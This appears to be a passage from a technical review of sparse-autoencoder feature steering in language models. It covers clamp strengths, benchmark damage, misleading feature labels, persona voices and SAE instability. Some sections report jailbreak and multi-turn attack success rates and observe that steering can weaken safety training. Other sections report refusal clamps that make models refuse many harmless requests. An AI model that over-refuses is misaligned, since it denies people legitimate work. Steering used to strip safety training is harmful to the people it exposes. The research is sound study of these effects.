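Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens behave like "water": their probability rises to a peak and then falls as the clamp gets stronger. Tokens unrelated to the concept peak at lower strengths than related ones, which leaves a range of strengths where words about the concept are likely but many other words are still possible. The peaks also depend on the text so far, so the best strength differs between prompts, as it did when Louapre tried to make Llama talk about the Eiffel Tower. At extreme strengths, only the tokens with the highest *M* remain likely, whatever the text, which resembles the endless repetition that very strong clamps produce.

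The theory uses a highly simplified model, which treats a concept as a fixed set of words and assumes that each text contains only one concept. Its steering direction is a difference of averages, not an SAE feature. The team reports that tests on eleven real language models support the theory's predictions, but we can't use the theory to find the useful range for a particular clamp.

### Anthropic's test of 29 features

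Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) looked for that range in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered the model with each of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, taken from the largest Sonnet SAE, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research.

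Steering between −5 and 5, a range the team called the "sweet spot", had relatively little effect on either test. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. The team was surprised that the same limits held for all 29 features.

If these strengths are multiples of a feature's maximum, as in the original Sonnet paper, then the clamp that made the model identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge was twice the upper limit. The sycophantic praise clamp, at 5 times the maximum, was exactly at that limit. Nobody has published knowledge scores for either clamp.

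The researchers then tested for changes in bias within this range. One test, BBQ, measures nine kinds of social bias. In another, the model chose between answers to questions about abortion and immigration. The table gives the main changes as the strength rose from −5 to 5.

| Feature | What the researchers measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | Up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | Up 13% |
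| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | Up 50 points |
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | Up 21.6 points |
| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers | Changed by 3.9 points |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | Down 47 points |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | Down 25 points |
| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion answers | Up 18 points, to 50% |
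| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration answers | Up 24 points |

Some of these effects match the features' labels. But the gender feature changed age bias more than gender bias, and the anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration over five times as much as the immigration feature did. Anthropic calls these off-target effects and suspects that the concepts are correlated inside the model. This is plausible for abortion and immigration, because people's views on the two often go together.

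All of these changes happened inside the sweet spot, where the knowledge scores looked healthy. Keeping the clamp in that range therefore doesn't rule out side effects. A model can score as well as before on an exam while its political answers shift by 20 points on a subject nobody meant to change.

Two features, "Neutrality and impartiality" and "Multiple perspectives and balance", tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias. Raising the second from 0 to 5 cut the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, but the overall score by only about 3%. This didn't lower accuracy on the bias test, though the first feature may have lowered it slightly. A feature that affects many behaviours at once is useful if it improves them all, and a persona would need something like this.

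The evaluation covered only 29 features out of millions, and the team had chosen them for their connection to bias, so none was an obvious candidate for giving the model a character. The accuracy estimates were noisy because they used only ten samples per question. Every test had a fixed set of answers, so the model never had to sustain a line of reasoning over many steered tokens.

### What a stronger refusal feature costs

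O'Brien and colleagues clamped the refusal feature they had found in Phi-3 Mini and tested the model on maths as well as knowledge. They used activations of 10, which they considered a good balance, and 12 to prioritise safety.

| Measure | No clamp | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Attacks over several turns that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
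| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The refusal figures come from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, many of them disguised as role-play or hypothetical scenarios. The clamp made the model harder to misuse, but at a strength of 12 the model also refused two-thirds of the harmless requests, and its maths score fell by more than half.

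Amplifying a refusal feature unsurprisingly leads to unnecessary refusals, but these don't explain the lower test scores, because the team found no case of the model refusing a test question. It gave wrong answers instead. On MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, it chose option C far more often than any other. Scores fell in every subject area, including mathematics.

Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, without clamping anything, lowered MMLU by only about 2 points and raised GSM8K by 3, so the SAE itself did not cause the damage. The problem was not specific to refusals either. Amplifying the philosophy feature could reduce the scores even more, and it led the model to invent facts, such as that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The model still answered correctly, without mentioning philosophy, when asked where the United Nations has its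 headquarters.

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at many more clamp strengths. Their results for the better of two refusal features show that the damage can be abrupt.

| Clamp value | Unsafe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1 | 67.5% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
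| 3 | 82.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 84.5% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

Raising the clamp from 2.5 to 3 increased refusals by about 2 points but almost eliminated the model's ability to solve maths problems, while MMLU fell by only 6 points. One reason may be that a maths solution takes many tokens, all generated under the clamp, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the answer, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one letter. The sweet spot that Anthropic found with short fixed answers may therefore be too wide for tasks that require longer ones.

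Other studies have found similar losses. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports that ordinary SAE steering improved safety scores on Qwen and Gemma models but lowered their MMLU scores. The loss can also depend heavily on the feature, unlike in Anthropic's test. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes steering Gemma 3 12B with three features, one at a time, at the same layer and strength setting. The model's score on GPQA, a difficult science test, fell from 37.9% to 33.3% with one feature, 20.2% with another and 13.6% with the third. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score about 25%, so with the third feature the model was probably failing to give usable answers rather than simply not knowing them.

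Steering can also weaken a model's safety training, because the operation that amplifies refusals can amplify harmful behaviour just as well.

O'Brien and colleagues don't claim to know why performance fell. They had expected a single feature to have more contained effects, and suggest that the features they found are less modular than they had assumed. Overlapping directions would explain the drop, but so would an activation vector that is too far from normal. *Angular Steering* (2025) provides some evidence for telling these explanations apart. It describes rotating the activation vector instead of adding to it, which keeps its length the same. Benchmark scores held up at most angles, but at some angles smaller models lost accuracy on every benchmark, which the paper attributes to interference from competing features. Keeping the length normal seems to help, but it doesn't remove the problem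 of overlap.

### Predicting side effects in advance

If overlap causes much of the damage, it should be possible to identify the worst features without steering them, since the directions are known beforehand. Duan tested this on 300 features in each of four models. For each feature, he added the decoder direction once, at a strength of 1, to the last token of various Wikipedia passages, and measured two things:

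- Stability is how consistently the feature changes the model's next-token scores. If it pushes them in the same direction after every passage, stability is close to 1.
- Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05.

He then tried to predict both from statistics that require no steering. These included how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is, how often other features are active alongside it, and its "direct-logit footprint", which is the effect its direction would have on the next-token scores if it skipped the remaining layers. He combined these statistics in a simple linear model and tested it on features not used to fit it. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values, where 0 means the prediction is useless and 1 means it ranks the features perfectly.

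| Model | Stability | Collateral spread | Strongest single predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Direct-logit footprint |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Length of the encoder vector |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Direct-logit footprint |

These predictions are useful, and much better than predictions based on how often a feature is active, but they only partly support the overlap explanation. In GPT-2 small, features with crowded neighbourhoods tended to disturb more of the other features. In Pythia, the geometry of the directions barely predicted collateral spread (a correlation of 0.09), although Pythia's features are nearly as crowded.

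To test whether the predictions could help someone choose better features, Duan ranked unseen features from clean to messy and steered with both ends of the list on new passages. He divided the collateral spread by the size of the feature's effect on the next-token scores, to avoid favouring features that do very little. By this measure, the "clean" features disturbed about 13% fewer others than the "messy" ones in GPT-2 small, 26% fewer in Llama and 4% fewer in Gemma, with no reliable difference in Pythia. Stability improved in GPT-2 small and Pythia but not in Llama or Gemma.

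It is unclear how far this carries over to persona clamps, which are much stronger and act on every token. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2 small, the advantage in collateral spread faded, as we'd expect if the predictions depend on the push being small. Movement in other features also doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, since some of it may be harmless and some may be necessary for the intended effect. For now, researchers can use the method to drop unpromising features from a long list with little compute, but they would still have to test the rest at the strength they intend to use.

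### Are crude settings to blame?

Defenders of steering can reply that these experiments held one feature at an extreme value on every token of every prompt, which is probably the most damaging way to steer. Researchers have proposed several gentler versions, some better tested than others.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the conditional steering they had proposed, which steers the model only when a classifier flags the prompt as unsafe. They also tried clamping two refusal features together, at high and low values.

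| Setting (Phi-3 Mini) | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clamp | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| One feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| One feature at 12, unsafe prompts only | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |
| Two features at 12 | 98.8% | 90.3% | 26.0% | 8.3% |
| Two features at 4 | Not reported | Not reported | 65.8% | 84.5% |

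The conditional clamp kept most of the safety gain and avoided nearly all of the damage. These results are probably close to a best case, because the classifier came from the makers of the Wild Guard test and also judged the refusals. More importantly, the method avoids damage by leaving the clamp off for ordinary prompts. This suits refusals, which should be rare. A persona should be present all the time, so the clamp would have to stay on and would cause the same damage as before.

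**Several features at lower strength.** The last row of the table is more encouraging for personas. Clamping two features at 4 lowered the model's MMLU score by 3 points, did not lower its GSM8K score, and blocked most attacks of one automated type. But the team didn't report whether it also made the model refuse ordinary unsafe requests, as clamping a single feature at 12 did. Clamping both features at 12 reduced MMLU to the level of guessing, so using more features evidently doesn't help unless each is clamped more weakly.

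Anthropic steered the user's question as well as the model's answer. It suggested that steering only the answer might give cleaner results, but did not try it. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) starts steering at the last token of the prompt. It selects features that are more active when the model answers correctly, and adds each one's direction at its average activation in correct answers, so no feature is pushed to several times its maximum.

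Steering Gemma 2 2B with a single feature raised MMLU only from 52.2% to 53.0% and left refusals of harmful requests at 46.6%. Steering with one feature in each layer raised MMLU to 55.5% and refusals to 73.8%, without increasing unnecessary refusals. Of the MMLU answers that this steering changed, 21% changed for the worse, compared with 41% with fine-tuning. This is good evidence that many small interventions can change behaviour without general damage.

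Maths was again the exception, with the average GSM8K score falling from 54.4% to 40.3%. The standard deviation over three runs was 24 points, probably because one run scored far lower while the other two barely changed. Keeping only the features that improved results in a validation test brought the average back to 53.1%.

Cho and colleagues chose their features to raise test scores, so the rise in most scores isn't surprising. A feature for villainy or extraversion has no such connection to correct answers. They also changed several settings at once, and the results don't show how the same features would have performed on the whole prompt. Steering only the reply may also weaken the intended effect. In the earlier experiment with honesty and compassion, it had noticeably weaker effects than steering every token.

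Anthropic worried that adding a fixed amount to a feature creates internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model, and suggested multiplicative steering as one alternative. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with their refusal feature. Multiplying its activation by 100 barely affected the test scores, but it had no effect on refusals of unsafe requests and increased refusals of safe ones. Multiplying by 500 reduced MMLU to 1.8%. The feature was evidently slightly active on ordinary exam questions, so a large enough factor raised it as high as an extreme clamp would.

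Reducing the strength as the reply goes on may work better than keeping it constant. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model* (2025) proposes this after finding that constant SAE steering often led to repeated words or wrong answers. However, a persona might fade as the strength drops, unless the text already generated is enough to sustain it.

An optimizer can also choose the combination of features, as in the spoken role-play system. *YaPO* (2026) uses this approach to adapt models to different cultures, and reports MMLU scores close to those of the unsteered model. The simpler methods it was compared with also barely affected MMLU, but their success at the cultural task depended heavily on the chosen strength. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) proposes adding an explicit penalty for moving the features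 away from their usual pattern in ordinary language, which would address the damage more directly.

Crude settings therefore explain much of the damage, at least for refusals and test-taking. The missing experiment is to turn on a group of persona features at natural strengths, steer only the reply, and give the model a long maths problem as well as a personality test.

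## Why does a feature's label often fail to predict what clamping it does?

Clamping a feature can leave the model fluent but have an effect that the feature's label doesn't suggest. For example, clamping Sonnet's gender bias feature changed the model's age bias. The label may be careless, but another possible reason is that labels usually describe the text on which a feature is active, while the effect of a clamp depends on what the later layers do with the feature's direction.

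A feature's label usually describes the inputs that activate it, which may not match the effect of clamping it. The encoder vector that detects those inputs is separate from the decoder vector that clamping scales, and training doesn't measure how the decoder vector affects the model's output.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often the text that activates a feature matches the feature's effect on the output. For each feature, they used a technique called the logit lens to work out which tokens its decoder direction would favour if it skipped the remaining layers and went straight to the model's output. They then calculated two scores from the top 20 tokens.

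To compute the input score, the team took between 20 and 100 sentences on which the feature was strongly active and picked out the most strongly activating token in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are on the list.

The output score measures whether turning the feature up makes the model produce tokens on the list. The team ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly, and found the listed token that came highest in the model's predictions. If that token has rank *r* and probability *p*, and the model's vocabulary has *V* tokens, then

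$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p \qquad\qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

A score near 1 means that steering makes the model almost certain to write one of the listed tokens next.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model write "school" over and over. The later layers apparently treat the feature as a sign that the last word was "primary", so they predict a word that often follows it. A feature for hair in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

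Arad and colleagues gave input and output scores to 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 features in all. Most features that scored high on one measure scored close to zero on the other. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Even the few features that scored well on both could behave oddly. For example, one whose top token was "contact" made the model keep writing about "lenses".

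The team then tested whether the output score helps choose features for steering. They counted how many listed tokens appeared in short steered continuations. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 across all features, but 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4, whereas removing the same number at random made no real difference. Some of this gain is expected because the score and the test use the same 20 tokens. But filtering also improved results on *AxBench*, where a language model judges the steered text.

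A high output score is a good reason to try a feature for a concrete subject such as hair, but the score is less useful for choosing persona features. Both scores tended to be low in the layers between the early and late groups, and the best-known persona experiments on Sonnet and GPT-4o used middle layers. A middle-layer feature may have a large effect that appears only after several more layers, and a list of 20 tokens can't capture a character trait. A low output score is therefore a poor reason to reject a feature for villainy or warmth.

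For traits, steering with each candidate feature and reading the results is safer than relying on its label. The OpenAI team did this before settling on the toxic persona feature. Labels are still useful for choosing candidates, since features chosen by label did better than random ones in the later study of open models.

### Is the bridge feature really about the bridge?

A label may not even describe all the text on which a feature is active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post on the Sonnet research, argues that the feature behind Golden Gate Claude is poorly named because it is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. The post concludes that naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly gives "a false sense of security".

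This is compatible with Templeton and colleagues' finding that the feature activates strongly on the bridge itself and more weakly on other landmarks. If both accounts are right, weak activations must be much more common than strong ones.

One reasonable defence of the label is that strong activations matter most for the model's behaviour. An activation at 5% of the maximum contributes only a twentieth as much to the reconstruction as one at the maximum. However, a weak activation could still matter when the model gives two words similar probabilities.

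How much the objection matters for clamping depends on the clamp value. A clamp at ten times the feature's maximum activation is far above every activation used to label the feature. The strong examples are a better guide to its effect than the weak ones, but none has an activation near that value. Weak activations matter more when the clamp is at zero. For example, switching off the bridge feature would also slightly change how the model processes other monuments, an effect the label doesn't indicate.

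### A replication on Llama 3.1

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with Llama 3.1 8B and the Llama Scope SAEs, which cover all 32 layers. A language model had written the features' labels.

The basic results held up. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose as test sentences became more closely related to coffee. Turning it up changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Turning up a feature for regret and sadness came closer to changing the model's manner, as it continued "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a melancholy story.

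Other results were less predictable. The strengths in the table appear to be multiples of the decoder vector, so we can't compare them directly with the multiples of a feature's maximum used in the Sonnet experiments.

| Feature's label | Layer | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis and related terms | 16 | 1 | Favourite sport changes from baseball to soccer |
| Tennis and related terms | 16 | 2 | Favourite sport becomes tennis |
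| Effects of coffee on health | 15 | 5 | Favourite drink becomes coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 15 | 6 and 8 | The model names hot tea first, then mentions coffee |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | 18 | 2, 5 and 10 | Example of a bird changes from hummingbird to American robin |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | 18 | −10 | The model avoids the word "exposure" when discussing photography |
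| References to coffee | 29 | −20 | The model avoids the word "coffin" and writes "casket" |

In the last two rows, the main problem is the label. The "coffee" feature in layer 29 activates on the letters "coff", and the "exposure" feature activates on the word "exposure" in any sense. Anyone who had tested them on a sentence about a coffin or a camera would have seen this and could have predicted the effect of steering. The pigeon feature is a more serious problem because it activates on the phrase "Racing Pigeon", yet steering with it produced robins.

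A label can also leave out the context that activates a feature. One feature's label is about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", but the feature isn't active on the word "coffee" alone. It is active after "cup of" or "drank", even if the drink is poison. A researcher who tested it on a list of drinks would conclude that it hardly works.

Ronge and colleagues got the best results from steering middle layers. Steering early layers tended to make the model behave chaotically, and steering late layers tended to have little effect. These results seem to contradict the finding that output features are concentrated in late layers. Llama's residual stream vector grows longer with depth, so steering at the same strength changes it proportionally less in a late layer, which may explain much of the disagreement.

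Some features also have misleading maximum activations. A feature for monetary values reached 156 on the marker that opens every text, and one for weight loss reached 100.5. Such features can have activations orders of magnitude lower on ordinary words, so a clamp at "ten times the maximum" would be far stronger than intended unless the researcher excluded the opening marker when measuring the maximum.

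The team acknowledges that these are selected examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often labels fail. The outputs were only 70 tokens long and used a fixed random seed, so the change from baseball to soccer might be a chance effect of disturbing the model slightly. Repeating the prompt with many seeds would help to settle this. The team reasonably argues that a few easily found failures are already worrying if the method is meant for safety-critical uses, but someone choosing a persona feature also needs to know the failure rate.

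### One feature, two voices

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested a few features much more thoroughly. They argue that researchers usually check a label by steering with one feature at one typical strength, which is a single cell in a grid. The grid's rows are a single feature, a group of features and a random direction, and its columns are different strengths. All their experiments use additive steering.

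One of their Qwen3-1.7B features had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on replies that began with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The team asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, 12 times each at five steering strengths. In the table, diversity is the number of different words divided by the total, relative to the unsteered replies. A reply counts as intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and has at least 60 different words per hundred.

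| Strength | Replies with a disclaimer | Diversity | Intact replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1 | 92.7% |
| 500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

Turning the feature up made disclaimers much rarer, although its label suggested there would be more of them, or at least no fewer. At a strength of 500, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher. When asked whether it was sentient, it wrote that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per hundred.

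However, only 12 of the 96 replies at this strength were intact. Most of the others kept repeating phrases about pondering the nature of self-examination. Clamping does change the voice on Qwen, but it also badly damages the text.

A feature in Gemma 2 2B provided a cleaner example. Its label described self-disclaimers and comparisons with humans. The team collected 36 replies at each strength, using three open-ended prompts. At −200, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while the share in which the model spoke mainly as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. Diversity was 0.98 and 88.9% of the replies were intact, so the text was about as good as unsteered text.

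If every reply used "we" and 61.1% still contained a disclaimer, most replies had both, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer. In one of their examples, the model wrote of "our ability to generate human-like text", so it still presented itself as an AI. Clamping the feature changed how the assistant spoke without giving it a new identity. The fall in disclaimers is what we'd expect from the label when the feature is turned down, but the use of "we" isn't.

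How surprising the Qwen result seems also depends on the wording of the label. When the team gave the feature's four most strongly activating replies to two separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7, both runs described introspective reflection on personal thoughts, and neither suggested "AI self-disclaimer". With that label, a contemplative voice would not have been very surprising. Given the steered replies instead, both runs described a philosophical framing "applied indiscriminately to any topic". The original replies could not show that the framing extended to other topics, because they all answered introspective questions.

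So part of the apparent gap between a feature's label and its effect comes from basing the label on a narrow set of texts. The team notes that it took its examples from its own experiment, and that a large, varied collection might have revealed the second voice without steering.

Other features had simpler effects. As the strength of a feature for humans creating art rose, the model used steadily more philosophical vocabulary, with only a slight drop at the highest strength. With a feature for metaphysical questions, philosophical vocabulary almost disappeared at a strength of 1,000 because the model's output broke down, not because the feature's effect reversed. At that strength, 88.9% of replies were word loops or similar nonsense.

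### Several features at once

Labels can be even less informative about what features do in combination. One experiment on Qwen used the self-disclaimer feature and two others, labelled as philosophy of mind and wonder at the cosmos. Qwen still wrote coherent recipes and tyre-changing instructions when any one of them was subtracted at a strength of 500. Subtracting all three produced texts with the usual layout but meaningless content, such as a recipe headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" that listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

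Steering with three features at once moves the activations further than steering with one, so the total distance might have caused the damage. To check this, the team compared the three features with random directions that moved the activations about as far. They also steered with one feature at a higher strength to match the distance, though not on Gemma.

| Model | Type of damage | Group of three | One feature, similar distance | Random directions |
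|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, features subtracted | Placeholder text | 9.7% | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| Gemma 2 2B, features added | Loops or very short replies | 58.3% | Not tested | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, features subtracted | Loops or very short replies | 20.8% | 12.5% | 0% |

The random directions did less of the listed damage in all three models, so the direction of a push matters as well as its size. But on Qwen, they still reduced diversity by a third, and 8.5% of the replies contained loops or were very short, compared with 4.2% for the group. The two kinds of push damaged Qwen differently, and placeholder text was the most distinctive kind of damage but not the only one.

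The evidence that the *group* has a special effect is weaker. On Llama, one feature did almost as much damage as three at a similar distance, and the difference could easily be chance. On Gemma, the group moved the activations by about 345. One of its features at a strength of 400 broke 38.9% of the replies, so distance may explain much of the damage there too. The best evidence for a group effect comes from Qwen. Five other groups of three features with the same total push produced no placeholder text in 360 replies, although many of those replies were damaged in other ways.

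From this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three Qwen features are "jointly necessary" for putting meaningful content into a text, which goes beyond the evidence. The team had selected these features for being more active in philosophical answers than in practical ones, so the features were probably almost inactive during a soup recipe. If so, subtracting them mostly pushes the model's activations in the opposite direction, which the later layers may process badly. Clamping all three features to zero would be a better test. If the model still wrote meaningful recipes, the features would not be necessary for writing them.

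The result is still a warning for anyone building a character from several features. Each feature may seem harmless when tested alone, and labels about philosophy and wonder give no reason to expect that clamping the features together will ruin a recipe.

### How broken text passes for a new persona

Turning up a feature can produce unfamiliar text that is either a new voice or a breakdown, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that common automatic checks are bad at telling the two apart. Their own basic detector flagged a reply if it had fewer than 20 characters, repeated one word at least six times in a row, or repeated one character at least 21 times in a row. When they added all three Qwen features at a strength of 500, the detector flagged none of the replies to practical requests, although none of those replies was intact and their diversity was only 0.35. The model was repeating whole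 phrases, which the detector does not check for.

Another common check measures how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model. This can favour the wrong text, because recycled phrases are easier to predict than a real change of voice. The contemplative replies scored 6.8 times as high as normal text, while one set of junk scored only 1.3 times as high, so discarding improbable text would have removed the contemplative replies and kept the junk.

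Both problems affected the team's search for more features with a second voice. They steered Qwen with each of the 50 top-ranked features at five strengths, generating 12,000 replies. Under criteria set in advance, a feature qualified if, at some strength, its typical vocabulary was at least 30 percentage points less common than at its peak, the basic detector flagged under 10% of the replies, and the improbability score was below twice the normal level.

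Only one feature met the criteria, and its replies were strings such as ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings". The commas between the words had kept the detector from detecting the repetition. The team then looked for large vocabulary changes of any kind and had the ten most changed sets of replies checked, but all ten were judged to be broken text.

The search may have missed other second voices, so it doesn't show that they are rare. Its criteria couldn't detect the self-disclaimer feature's contemplative voice, because the feature's typical vocabulary became more common and the replies were too improbable to qualify. Qwen was also a poor model for the search, since clamping strong enough to change its manner had usually already damaged its text.

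Llama would be a better choice. Turning up one of its features brought encyclopedic language about AI into 50% to 80% of replies to practical requests, and 83.3% of those replies were intact. But the team ran the search only on Qwen, so nobody knows how common the effect is.

### Why there may be no single feature for a persona

Even with better labels and checks, looking for "the" feature of a persona would still be problematic, because the set of features depends partly on the SAE's training.

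A larger SAE often splits a concept among several features, as happened with San Francisco in the Sonnet SAEs. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in a single layer of Llama, with labels such as "cafés and coffee culture" and "coffee and its cultural significance". They chose ten words or phrases to match each label and measured how active all five features were on each set. The intended feature was the most active on only two of the five sets. The labels imply finer distinctions than the features make, at least on isolated words and phrases.

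Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied splitting in two ways. They moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and found that some added information the smaller SAE lacked, while others could replace features it already had. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, which often broke a feature down into a combination of features from a smaller SAE. There may therefore be no SAE size that gives a complete set of features that can't be split further. They suggest choosing the size to suit the task.

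One SAE might therefore have a single broad feature for villains, while another has separate features for threats, sarcasm and boasting. Clamping one of the narrow features would produce only part of the character. Similarly, when a study finds ten features related to misalignment, that count may depend as much on the SAE as on the model.

Sometimes a general feature is inactive where a more specific one is active, which is called **absorption**. For example, a feature for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion" because the "lion" feature already includes that information. The general feature's label looks right, but it has exceptions that the feature's strongest examples don't reveal.

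The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that every pirate in the training text is a villain, and that villainy and piracy correspond to perpendicular directions **u** and **w**, each of length 1. Text about a pirate then has the vector **u** + **w**. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

- It can use a villain feature with direction **u** and a pirate feature with direction **w**, both with an activation of 1. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2, multiplied by λ.
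- It can use only a pirate feature, with direction **u** + **w** and an activation of 1. This direction has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.

Both options reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the second has a lower loss. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) proves that whenever a specific feature occurs only alongside a more general one, the sparsity loss falls as the specific feature absorbs more of the general one, and reconstruction stays just as good.

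Because of absorption, turning up the pirate feature would make the model more villainous as well as more nautical, although the label covers only pirates. Clamping the villain feature to zero would do nothing on text about pirates, because the feature is already off there, but subtracting a fixed multiple of **u** would still have an effect. Subtraction may therefore be more reliable than clamping to zero for removing a persona.

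In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. They matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other, and counted it as shared if comparing encoder vectors and comparing decoder vectors both gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, only 42% of about 33,000 features were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they compared nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, an average of about 35% of each SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

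The features that weren't shared tended to be harder to interpret, but some had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher might therefore find a convincing persona feature in one SAE and no equivalent in another trained the same way.

An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed, based on two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies with high agreement across seeds used smaller SAEs with the ReLU rule. They also found that agreement was higher for ReLU than for TopK and fell as the number of features grew. Their percentages may not carry over exactly to persona experiments, because most of their SAEs read the output of an MLP, while most persona experiments use the residual stream.

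The disagreement may matter less than these figures suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that features that reappear across training runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in text. As a group, though, they lie in regions of the activation space that do reappear from run to run, but each SAE divides them into different features.

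If villainy occupies such a region, two teams could clamp features with different index numbers and labels and still push the model in much the same way. Comparing decoder directions and steered behaviour would reveal this, even if comparing labels did not. Before treating a feature as the source of a persona, it is also worth training a second SAE to check whether the feature, or at least its effect, reappears.

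## Does clamping work better than a prompt or another steering method?

A prompt usually works better than a clamp for making a model bring up a subject or behave in a certain way. A one-paragraph instruction to mention the Eiffel Tower scored nearly four times as well as steering Llama with its Eiffel Tower feature. It's less clear how clamping compares with other methods that change the model's activations. The result depends largely on how many examples each method gets and whether the researcher knows in advance which trait to look for.

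### Seven cases on Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, the Sonnet team ran a small comparison between steering with features and steering with "few-shot" vectors. It chose seven features that had already steered the model successfully and could be found with just one or two pairs of example texts. For each concept, it also built a vector from such examples by averaging the middle-layer activations at the last token of the positive examples and subtracting the average for the negative examples. It then added a multiple of this vector to the model's activations.

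The few-shot vectors for gender bias and agreement worked about as well as the features. In the other five cases (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), the team could steer the model usefully only with the feature.

The team tuned the vectors' strengths by hand, judged the results by eye, and said that a rigorous comparison would need more work. It also noted that researchers can often collect more than a few examples, in which case other methods may do as well as features or better. All seven cases were ones where the feature had worked, so the comparison could not have found a vector that succeeded where a feature failed.

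The number of examples matters because any two texts differ in many ways besides the trait. Suppose that the activations for each pair of texts differ by the trait's direction **t** plus an incidental difference **r**, which reflects things like topic and wording. Averaging over *n* pairs gives

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{t} + \frac{1}{n}(\mathbf{r}_1 + \mathbf{r}_2 + \dots + \mathbf{r}_n)$$

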